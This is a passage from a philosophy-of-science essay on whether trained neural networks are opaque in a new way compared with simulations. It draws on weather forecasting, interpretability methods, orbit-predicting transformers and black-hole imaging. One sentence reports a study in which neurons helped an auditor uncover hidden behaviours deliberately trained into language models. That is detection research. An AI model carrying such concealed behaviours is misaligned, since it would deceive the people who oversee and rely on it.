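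The networks could transfer some knowledge. When the researchers removed only the strong western Pacific cyclones from the training data, the networks still predicted that storms there would intensify, apparently because they had learned from other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure is just as low, because different physical processes drive them. Transfer depended on how the storms work and not just on whether the pressure values were familiar, which is more than one would expect from simple memorisation.

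Sun and colleagues also examined whether the forecasts obey a known law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f·V

where g is the strength of gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. The pressure surface is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and it dips towards the centre. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a forecast contained the same wind but half the slope, its winds and pressures would not fit together, since that slope can balance only 35 metres per second.

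The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, and did so about as badly when the networks were trained on all the data. Those networks still forecast the strongest storms fairly well, so their success there cannot depend on getting the balance right. The test showed that they had not learned the balance, but it did not show what they relied on instead.

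The IFS has no separate rule for this balance either, but it contains the equations of motion, from which a meteorologist can derive the balance on paper before running the program. The researchers could not do this for FourCastNet and had to run the experiment.

Other networks do better on other tests. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classical experiments on the network Pangu-Weather, none of which resembled its training data. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics, the network produced the winds that theory predicts near the source, and large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN predicted the storm's position better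 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN's peak winds were too weak, but once the researchers allowed for this, wind and pressure were related much as they are in ECMWF's analyses. This is a looser test than the balance equation, because it uses only the strongest wind and the lowest pressure in each storm.

The evidence bears on opacity because researchers found out which dynamics each network had learned only when they tested it, one property at a time, and networks with similar overall skill had learned different dynamics. As with the simulations of Sagittarius A*, failure alone does not make a model opaque.

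### Does theory in the architecture make a difference?

The philosopher Phillip Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that theoretical constraints on a network's design can partly replace the interpretation that generic networks lack. Without such constraints or an interpretation, users' only argument for a claim about the world is that it matches the model's output.

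Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If amino acids A and B are 4 ångströms apart, and B and C are 5 apart, then A and C cannot be more than 9 apart. AlphaFold2's design imposes this rule on the distances it estimates. According to Kieval, such constraints give researchers a reason to believe that the network has picked up real structure in its target, though later evidence could defeat that reason. They have a weaker reason to believe this of a generic network that predicts equally well.

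The weather cases partly support this. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that physical limits on the outputs substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow. These limits, such as the rule that rainfall cannot be negative, exclude some absurd forecasts but contain little information about how rain forms. NeuralGCM's equations of motion constrain it far more. Models therefore differ greatly in how much theory their architecture contains, and it is unclear how much is enough.

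Kieval counts the weather network GraphCast among the successful models whose architecture is tailored to their task. Zhang and colleagues, who tested it on record-breaking weather, describe it as using no knowledge of physical principles. Both descriptions can be right, because a design can suit the data without containing any laws of physics. In that case, the tailoring gives little reason to expect good forecasts in new conditions. Adding a law of physics may not help either. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance of wind and pressure would let FourCastNet forecast storms of a strength missing from its training data, because it failed mainly for lack of examples.

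Kieval's distinction also concerns the reasons for relying on a network, not what people know about its content. He accepts that the internal representations remain largely inaccessible even in a constrained network. A theory-based architecture can therefore narrow what a network might have learned without removing what-opacity.

### Do the cases form a scale?

| Case | What people wrote | What training fixed | What may remain unknown |
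|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | The equation to solve | An approximate solution | How the network computes it |
| Emulator of a simulation | The simulation it imitates | Which regularities it copies | Whether it responds for the same reasons |
| Hybrid atmosphere model | The equations of motion | The effects of small-scale processes | Which processes and errors the learned part covers |
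| Weather network | Variables, loss and some limits | The whole step from one state to the next | Which regularities the forecasts depend on |

The cases seem to form a scale, and a system's place on it depends more on how much of its content people specified beforehand or can read afterwards than on the share of its parameters that were learned. For example, training sets every weight of a physics-informed network, yet its users know what it is supposed to compute.

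Networks trained on ERA5 still depend heavily on simulation, because a physics-based model helped produce their data. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that goes beyond the systems in the table by removing this dependence. It learns from measurements from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft, and it starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of these measurements, without any analysis from the IFS.

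A scale from transparent simulations to opaque networks has no sharp boundary, but people may still lack different knowledge at each end. Some intermediate cases are mixtures. For example, a physics-informed network with an unknown friction coefficient has one parameter that had a meaning before training and many that did not. Changing the proportions would not turn one sort of parameter into the other.

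The hybrid spring is a harder case for the new-kind view because its learned term is partly friction and partly a correction for the stepping rule, so its meaning is a matter of degree. But two things can differ in an important way even if one changes gradually into the other. For example, liquid carbon dioxide kept above its critical pressure turns into a thin gas without boiling when heated, but it still matters a great deal whether a tank holds the liquid or the gas.

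To refute a difference in kind, defenders of the degree view would have to show that people at both ends of the spectrum lack the same knowledge. The spring example suggests that they lack different knowledge. The modeller who wrote the program may not know how much of the 0.68 comes from friction, but does know that friction is one of the candidates. Someone who has only the weights of a network trained on the recording must also discover that friction is a candidate.

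## Can researchers find out what a network has learned?

A network's weights come without a list of candidates, and how much this matters depends on what interpretability methods can do. These are techniques for finding out what a trained network responds to or computes. If ordinary research with them can remove what-opacity, networks resemble large programs that nobody has finished checking, which strengthens the degree view. The new-kind view is stronger if something particular to what-opacity prevents its removal.

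### Tracing an output back to the inputs

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. One of them, integrated gradients, works like this:

1. Choose a neutral starting input, such as all zeros.
2. Move in small steps from there to the real input, and at each step measure how fast the output changes with each variable.
3. For each variable, average these rates and multiply by the distance the variable moved.

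The credits add up to the total change in the output. For example, the trained spring network predicts about 0.980 × position + 0.097 × velocity. If the position is 0.5 and the velocity is −2, position gets a credit of 0.490 and velocity gets −0.194.

Credits show which inputs mattered but not how the network combined them. Suppose one network adds its two inputs and another multiplies them. Given the inputs 2 and 2, both networks output 4, and integrated gradients gives each input a credit of 2 in both cases. This is a serious limit in particle physics, where the mass of a decayed particle depends on a particular combination of energies and angles.

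DeepMind's team used integrated gradients on the protein network that Boge discusses. For pairs of amino acids in direct contact, the inputs ranked as most important all involved the local structures, such as helices, that one or both amino acids belonged to. The researchers could check this pattern because experiments had already determined the shapes of the proteins. But someone without the concept of a helix would have had a long list of important pairs and no obvious way to summarise it.

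### Looking for a known quantity inside

A probe tests whether researchers can read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. They record the activations of the hidden units on many inputs and look for a weighted sum of these activations that matches the quantity. They usually report the match as R², the share of the quantity's variation that the weighted sum accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match.

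A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. Before training, the two hidden units of the spring network computed 0.5 × position − 0.3 × velocity and 0.2 × position + 0.8 × velocity, with negative results replaced by zero. Whenever both units are active, the sum

0.217 × first unit − 0.543 × second unit

equals −0.5 × velocity, which is exactly the force of friction. The probe therefore finds friction, with an R² of 1, in a network that has never seen a spring. It succeeds because friction is proportional to velocity, and velocity was an input.

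Other interpretability methods share this problem with probes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probes, sparse dictionaries and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

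### Building a dictionary of features

With both attribution and probing, researchers must say in advance which variables interest them. A sparse dictionary is more open-ended. It is based on the idea that a layer may use more features than it has units, so that each feature is a pattern across several units.

Suppose a layer uses two units to represent three features. Feature A sets the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three features, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Someone who knows the three patterns can still tell which features are active if only one or two are active at once. If all three are active, their patterns cancel to (0, 0), which looks the same as when none are active.

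Researchers find such patterns by training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder. It has to rebuild the layer's activity from a long list of patterns while using only a few at a time:

loss = rebuilding error + penalty × total strength of the patterns used

The researchers then collect the inputs on which each pattern is strongest, propose a description, and test it on other inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* splits a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic compared the features with single units using a human evaluator who did not know which was which.

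A dictionary is more relevant to what-opacity than a probe because it can list features that nobody thought of beforehand. But it only approximates the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers inserted one of the best dictionaries of the time into a language model, the model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Much of what the model had learned might therefore be missing from the list, even if every feature on it were readable.

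### Changing the activity and watching the output

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information they have found in it through interventions, which change its hidden units directly. In the untrained spring network, suppose the position is 1 and the velocity is 0.5. The hidden units are at 0.35 and 0.60, the probe gives a friction of −0.25, and the network predicts 0.45. A researcher changes the units to 0.20 and 1.00, which doubles the friction reading to −0.50 and leaves the position reading the same. Stronger friction would hold the mass back, so the prediction should fall. It rises to 0.52 because the change affects the prediction as extra speed would, so the probe's "friction" reading fails the test.

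| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which inputs affected an output | How the network combined them |
| Probe | Whether a known quantity is readable | Whether the network uses it |
| Sparse dictionary | Candidate features that nobody listed | What they mean and what is missing |
| Intervention | Whether a proposed part affects the output as predicted | Whether another explanation fits as well |

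Only interventions give good evidence about the procedure a network uses. Nanda and colleagues, for example, removed frequencies from their addition network. To find features of the data in Boge's sense, researchers can also intervene on the data, as Chang and colleagues did with the particle mass. None of these methods alone can show that a feature is a cause in the world, because that requires studying the world itself.

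### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

Astronomers could predict planetary orbits before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned the law of gravity.

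Researchers simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues call these quantities the state. They reasoned that a network which had learned the theory should use the state when it learns something new from a few examples. Their test, the inductive bias probe, had four steps:

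1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state.
2. Train the network a little further on a few examples of that quantity.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 such quantities, and compare the results with those of a reference model that receives the state directly.

The network did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

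The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity. Newton's law says that

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. With 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the network's other force predictions were poor. The team also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a computer search to find a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was

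F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

This formula doesn't contain the distance, so moving a planet twice as far from its sun would leave the force unchanged, whereas under Newton's law the force would fall to a quarter. The same search recovered the correct law from the reference model every time.

This is good evidence that the network had not organised what it learned around Newton's theory. The formulas are weaker evidence of what it had learned instead, because they describe its estimates of force after extra training, not how it predicted orbits. The researchers could infer very little about either question from the network's excellent predictions.

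Vafa and colleagues got further with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then trained one of them further to draw the board. The boards it drew were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same moves as the true board. This gave the researchers a description of what the network tracked, though not the obvious one. Instead of the full board, it seemed to have recovered just enough of the position to determine which moves were possible.

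### Forces or ellipses?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest what an orbit network may learn instead of Newton's law. They first looked for faults in the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represented positions so poorly could hardly work out how force depends on distance.

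Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. If it sees only two, it can use the approximate rule

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Everything except the acceleration term is simple arithmetic on the two positions. In the study's units, with a time step of 0.2, that term is about 0.04 towards the sun at a distance of 1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 2. To predict well, the network has to learn how the pull weakens with distance. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

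The probes matched this reasoning:

| Positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

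Since these were different networks, the results do not show that the original one had learned ellipses. They also rest on probes, which cannot establish that a network uses what they find, although the contrast between the two rows makes an accident less likely. Even so, the exchange favours the degree view, because researchers formed a hypothesis about a puzzling network and tested it by changing one condition at a time, much as they would with a puzzling simulation.

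But Liu and colleagues already knew what to look for, and scientists often don't. Physicists have known about both ellipses and gravitational force for more than three centuries, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires such knowledge. If the networks had used a third description that no physicist had thought of, both columns of the table might have shown values around 0.9, and nobody would have known what column to add.

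### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because single hidden units, or neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that a network with too few neurons to give each feature its own represents unrelated features with the same neurons.

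In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to establish the older view. As Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) summarises the argument, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, and other neurons come to detect related patterns during training. For example, one that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

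Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

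Other work supports parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fired for two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel, but both times it pushed the model towards the answer "John". The researchers tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts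 on different inputs.

Cammarata's colleagues have published the most thorough checks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in a larger Qwen model and write a short description of each. They then tested what another model could do with only the description:

- It told passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
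- It simulated the neuron's strong activity well enough to undo 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Beating random text is fairly easy, since random text rarely contains what a neuron responds to. The other two tests are harder, because a vague or mistaken description would probably fail them. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

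### How far the neuron findings go

Some researchers dispute the findings. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, whose team studied the addition network, also disagrees with Cammarata.

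Researchers disagree partly about which levels of a neuron's activity matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is unusually high or low, roughly in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range of values. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the very highest activity accounts for only a tiny part of a neuron's effect, and that weaker activity often comes from quite different inputs. Both findings may be right, since the studies looked at different networks and "highest" can cover a wider or narrower range. The type of network matters too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did.

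Even if most neurons are readable individually, a person still has to work out what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons 23 open models need to keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

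A network with 286,000 readable neurons at work on each word would be opaque in the way a weather simulation is, because every number would stand for something but there would be too many to follow. If Cammarata is right, much of what looked like a new kind of opacity in language models was this older kind, combined with a lack of good tools.

It is less clear whether the neuron findings extend to networks used in science. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their neurons unsurprisingly track things people have words for, such as the name John. A network trained on the momenta of particles has no such source of human concepts. Even if each of its neurons tracked a single feature, researchers might not recognise that feature. The findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that networks scramble whatever they learn, but they provide little evidence about whether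 researchers can interpret unfamiliar features.

### Can researchers recognise a feature they have no concept for?

Before the recent studies, Boge objected that interpretability methods give researchers inputs, numbers or pictures that they have to interpret with concepts they already have. The successes in particle physics and protein science came from benchmarks with known answers, and Boge argues that they do not show the methods would work in a real discovery.

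Boge describes the case he thinks is most likely to cause trouble. Physicists are exploring data with little guidance from theory. They use unsupervised learning, in which a network groups data without human labels that would hint at what each group means. The network picks out an unexpected phenomenon that can't be understood without a radically new concept. Michael Faraday's concept of magnetic lines of force took about two decades to develop fully, and Boge sees no reason to expect a standard interpretability method to deliver something comparable.

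The objection is strongest against probes, because researchers have to supply the answer before they can test for it, and weaker against methods that are not told the answer. Chemists calibrate an instrument on known samples before using it on unknown ones, and a benchmark can serve the same purpose if the method has to find the answer by itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that had received extra training. Somebody had planted those behaviours, but the auditor still had to discover them. But the auditor could presumably understand the behaviours once it found them, which is the step Boge doubts.

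Researchers can also learn about a feature they cannot name. They can collect inputs that activate it, create new inputs that do the same, and switch it off to see which predictions get worse. Tigges and colleagues did all of this with neurons that turned out to have short descriptions, but the procedure does not require a feature to have a name. This might give researchers a reliable account of when the feature occurs. That would reduce what-opacity in Boge's sense, since they would know which property of the data the network depends on. It would not yet tell them why the feature occurs or anything about the mechanism behind the data.

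In chess, people have learned from a network without first having its ideas explained in words. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked with concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), grandmasters studied these concepts by solving puzzles. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to say how completely.

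This counts against the view that people can find in a network only what they already have a concept for. But the grandmasters were experts in a game whose rules they knew completely, and they could check their answers to the puzzles. Physicists who tried to learn an unfamiliar feature from collision data would have examples to practise on, but they would also need to find out what in nature produces it. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce solutions physicists cannot understand, probably soon. He also thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

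Scientists have often had to form new concepts to make sense of surprising measurements. Networks are unusual because, when one has learned something unfamiliar, researchers may need a new concept just to say what it has learned. Physicists may also need a new concept to explain a simulation's results, but they can usually say what the program represents without one.

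## What follows for trust and understanding on each view?

Scientists may have good reasons to rely on a network even if they cannot say what it has learned, just as sailors steered by compass long before anyone could explain magnetism. But scientists usually want explanations as well as reliable answers, and opacity may matter more for one than for the other.

### Trust without following the steps

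If networks are just more opaque than simulations, scientists can borrow the arguments they already use to justify trusting simulations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) develops one such argument, called computational reliabilism. It holds that researchers may believe a simulation's results without following its inner workings if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

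Scientists also need reasons to think that their checks are reliable. For example, if a faulty random-number generator sets the starting positions in Schelling's model of segregation, the results may mislead even though the rest of the program is sound. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation: researchers check both the calculation and its fit to the target.
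- Robustness analysis: they build several different models and look for results that all of them share.
- A history of successes and failures: they use techniques that have a record in earlier simulations.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect.

They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

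In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the same account to medical AI. They wrote that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Durán and Formanek had already expected their account to cover other uses of computers if the right checks were available.

However, some of the checks work less well for networks. Halving the time step of the spring simulation roughly halved its error, because the program was approximating the solution of a known equation. Researchers can check that the training code applies the update rule correctly, but a network trained on recordings has no equation it is supposed to solve, so verification can cover much less.

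Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result, is also harder to interpret for neural networks. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population that fell ill was 5 to 10 percent larger in the second. The modellers could explain the difference because the second simulation assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Researchers usually have no such list of assumptions to compare when two networks disagree, and networks may agree because they learned from the same data. Sun and colleagues trained several weather networks on data without strong cyclones, so agreement among those networks that a storm would stay weak would have been poor evidence.

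Expert knowledge matters most where observations are scarce. Durán and Formanek say this is the situation in climate science, where researchers often cannot validate a simulation directly. A specialist can judge whether a cloud formula is sensible without waiting decades to see if its predictions come true. The same specialist can recognise an absurd forecast from a network but cannot judge whether the network's weights are sensible. Trust in a network is therefore hardest to justify where there are few observations to test it against.

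### When no theory says where a model will fail

Validation carries over best, since researchers can compare any model's output with observations. But observations never cover all conditions, and theory helps people judge how far beyond them to trust a model. The spring simulation assumes that the pull is proportional to the stretch. A physicist knows that real springs stop behaving this way if stretched far enough, and can find the limit by hanging weights on the spring.

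Suppose that a spring network learns only from swings of up to 1 metre, and that it happens to have an extra hidden unit that responds only beyond 1.2 metres:

h = max(0, position − 1.2)

This unit outputs zero for every training example, so the update rule never changes its weights. Its output weight stays at its random starting value, say 0.6. If the other units learn the motion perfectly, the network passes every test on swings of up to 1 metre. If someone then releases the mass at 1.5 metres, it should be at 1.47 metres after 0.1 seconds. But the extra unit now outputs 0.3, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the network predicts 1.65 metres, as if the mass had moved outwards against the pull of the spring. More tests within the original range could not have revealed this error. Someone could find the unit by reading the weights of such a small network, but this would be much harder in a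 large one.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a real failure of this sort. Cosmologists trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from data on a single galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10 percent. But models trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulations did not work on galaxies from the SIMBA simulations, and vice versa. Doboszewski and Elder say that differences between the simulations may be responsible, but that this is hard to establish because nobody knows what the network learned.

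Defenders of the degree view can reply that simulations also fail outside tested conditions, especially if they contain many fitted parameters. That is true, and theory is little help in predicting when a parameter without physical meaning will stop working. But most simulations contain parts that people can test separately, as the physicist does with the spring. A network trained only on data usually has none, so a good validation score is weaker evidence of how it will perform in new conditions.

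### Conditions for black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers can rely on an opaque method without first making it transparent. The Event Horizon Telescope observes for about a week a year, and the analysis already takes so long that an image from 2018 data came out in 2024. Planned extensions would eventually allow observations all year. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but its users would have to trust methods they may not understand.

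Doboszewski and Elder start from an easier case, a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network, which then found 2,487 further candidates. Experts confirmed 1,701 of them. The researchers did not need to know how the network worked, because they could check its training data and its results. But since nearly a third of the candidates remained unconfirmed, the network deserved trust only in combination with the experts.

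From cases like this, Doboszewski and Elder derive four conditions:

1. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices may introduce.
3. They should test the method where they already have other evidence before they draw conclusions from it.
4. The results should agree with those of independent methods.

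The first two conditions always apply. If a method also meets the third, astronomers can use it in familiar conditions, for instance to observe the same black hole again at the same resolution. To use it outside familiar conditions, they need the fourth. Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to require that such a method also be explainable.

They test these conditions on PRIMO, an algorithm that produced a sharper image of the black hole M87*. The telescopes measure only some of an image's components, which range from broad shapes to fine detail, so an algorithm has to fill in the rest. PRIMO's developers took 30,720 snapshots from simulations of gas around black holes and extracted the patterns that make them up. The algorithm searches for the combination of patterns that best fits the measurements, and this combination supplies the missing components.

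For example, suppose one fine detail in the simulated images is always 0.4 times as strong as a broad shape. If the telescopes measure a strength of 10 for the broad shape, PRIMO will give the fine detail a strength of 4. This is correct only if the real black hole resembles the simulated ones in this respect.

PRIMO does not use a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder worry less about its algorithm than about errors it could inherit from the simulations it is trained on. The danger is smaller for M87*, which some simulations reproduce well, than for Sagittarius A*, which none fully reproduces. Some tests are reassuring. After training on simulated black holes with one spin rate, PRIMO could reconstruct images of others with different rates. The method also worked when researchers used patterns from random blobs instead of simulated black holes, though it needed more patterns.

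The extra detail is harder to justify. It is finer than anything the telescopes can resolve, so astronomers cannot test it against earlier images, as the third condition requires. The fourth condition is also hard to meet, because the developers based their choice of the black hole's mass partly on the 2019 image, which came from the same observations. Any agreement between PRIMO and the older methods is therefore not fully independent. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should not rely on the extra detail. PRIMO's developers also published a version of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution.

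This case gives the degree view some support, since the most serious doubts come from simulations. Doboszewski and Elder also intend their conditions to apply to opaque methods in general. But a simulation of the climate in 2100 would fail the third condition, because nobody has observed that climate, and the fourth is hard to meet because many climate models share assumptions. The well-tested physics in the program gives climate scientists another reason to take such simulations seriously. The four conditions do not include this reason, and it does not apply to a network trained only on data.

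### Networks that only suggest hypotheses

Trust in a network matters less if scientists use it only to get ideas. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede applies an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, where they show that it is true. Duede argues that opacity is a problem mainly in the context of justification.

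One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of a knot were related to an algebraic property called its signature, but had no precise idea how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 percent of the time, when guessing would have given about 25 percent, so there was probably a relation to find. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most and found three. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and made a conjecture. After finding counterexamples and correcting the conjecture, they proved that

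|2 · signature − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

where c is a constant and vol and inj are two other geometric properties of the knot. The proof does not mention the network, so no doubt about the network can weaken it.

In Duede's other example, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On the scale used for the particle-physics networks, where guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. None of the three was an input or an output of the network. Duede argues that the improved theory is supported by its own physics and predictions, whatever the network represents.

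Both examples support Duede's claim about justification, but in each the researchers reduced what-opacity before they had a useful hypothesis. The mathematicians had to learn which inputs mattered, and the geophysicists had to find quantities that matched the predictions. Duede points out that the mathematicians could have found the important inputs by trying different combinations, without examining the network's gradients. They would still have been learning which features of the data the network's success depended on, the unknown that concerns Boge. If the geophysicists had found no familiar quantity that matched, they would have known that a better theory was possible but not what it should contain.

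Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, as they do with predicted protein shapes. He thinks a good record on test data usually falls short of the standard of justification in most disciplines. Computational reliabilists would disagree, because they think a good record can help justify belief.

Duede also argues that trust in networks is unlike both trust in instruments and trust in experts. People often trust a thermometer because they know why the liquid in it expands, and they can ask an expert for reasons. They don't have that kind of understanding of a network that sorts particle collisions, and they can't ask it for reasons. But Boge points out that scientists also trust some instruments they understand only roughly, so networks may differ less from instruments than Duede suggests.

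### Do scientists keep control?

Humphreys feared that opaque representations would push human scientists away from the centre of science. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti replies that scientists can still control much of what matters. He says they have more control when a tool's behaviour better matches their discipline's standards, and when they can better follow its workings in that discipline's terms. Biologists have both kinds of control when they copy DNA in the laboratory, because they have benchmarks for every step.

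In cancer research, control depends on the researchers' goal. A network that uses very many features may not help explain how genes and proteins interact to produce a tumour. But if researchers only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, without knowing how its parts correspond to biological processes.

People also make many of the decisions that shape a network. Suppose that 100 samples in a collection contain tumours. At a strict setting, a network finds 57 of them and raises 3 false alarms. At a lenient setting, it finds 95 but raises 35 false alarms. Researchers have to decide whether missed tumours or false alarms are worse, and they would still have to decide this if they could completely explain the network's weights.

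Ratti also sees influence in the other direction. Networks are better at classifying tumours than at explaining them, so biologists who adopt networks may start to value classification more and explanation less. This limits his reply to Humphreys, because scientists who keep control only by giving up a question they used to ask have still lost something to opacity.

### A gap between discovery and explanation

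Boge expects opacity to be the biggest problem in the kind of discovery for which he doubts that interpretability methods will be enough. In these cases, the research is exploratory, the network is unsupervised, and the finding is unexpected and requires new concepts. Researchers then have no theory to suggest what to look for and no labels to show which kinds of event the network is separating. Because the finding is unexpected, they probably have no description ready, and they can't work one out from familiar concepts.

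Particle physicists already use methods that could lead to such a situation. They can train a network to compress records of collisions and rebuild them. Because the network is trained mostly on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, and physicists can flag these as possible signs of a new particle. Boge mentions a test in which such a network still detected unusual events when its training data contained some of them, provided there were not too many. Physicists would not have to say in advance what they were looking for, but they might find a set of unusual collisions without knowing what they had in common.

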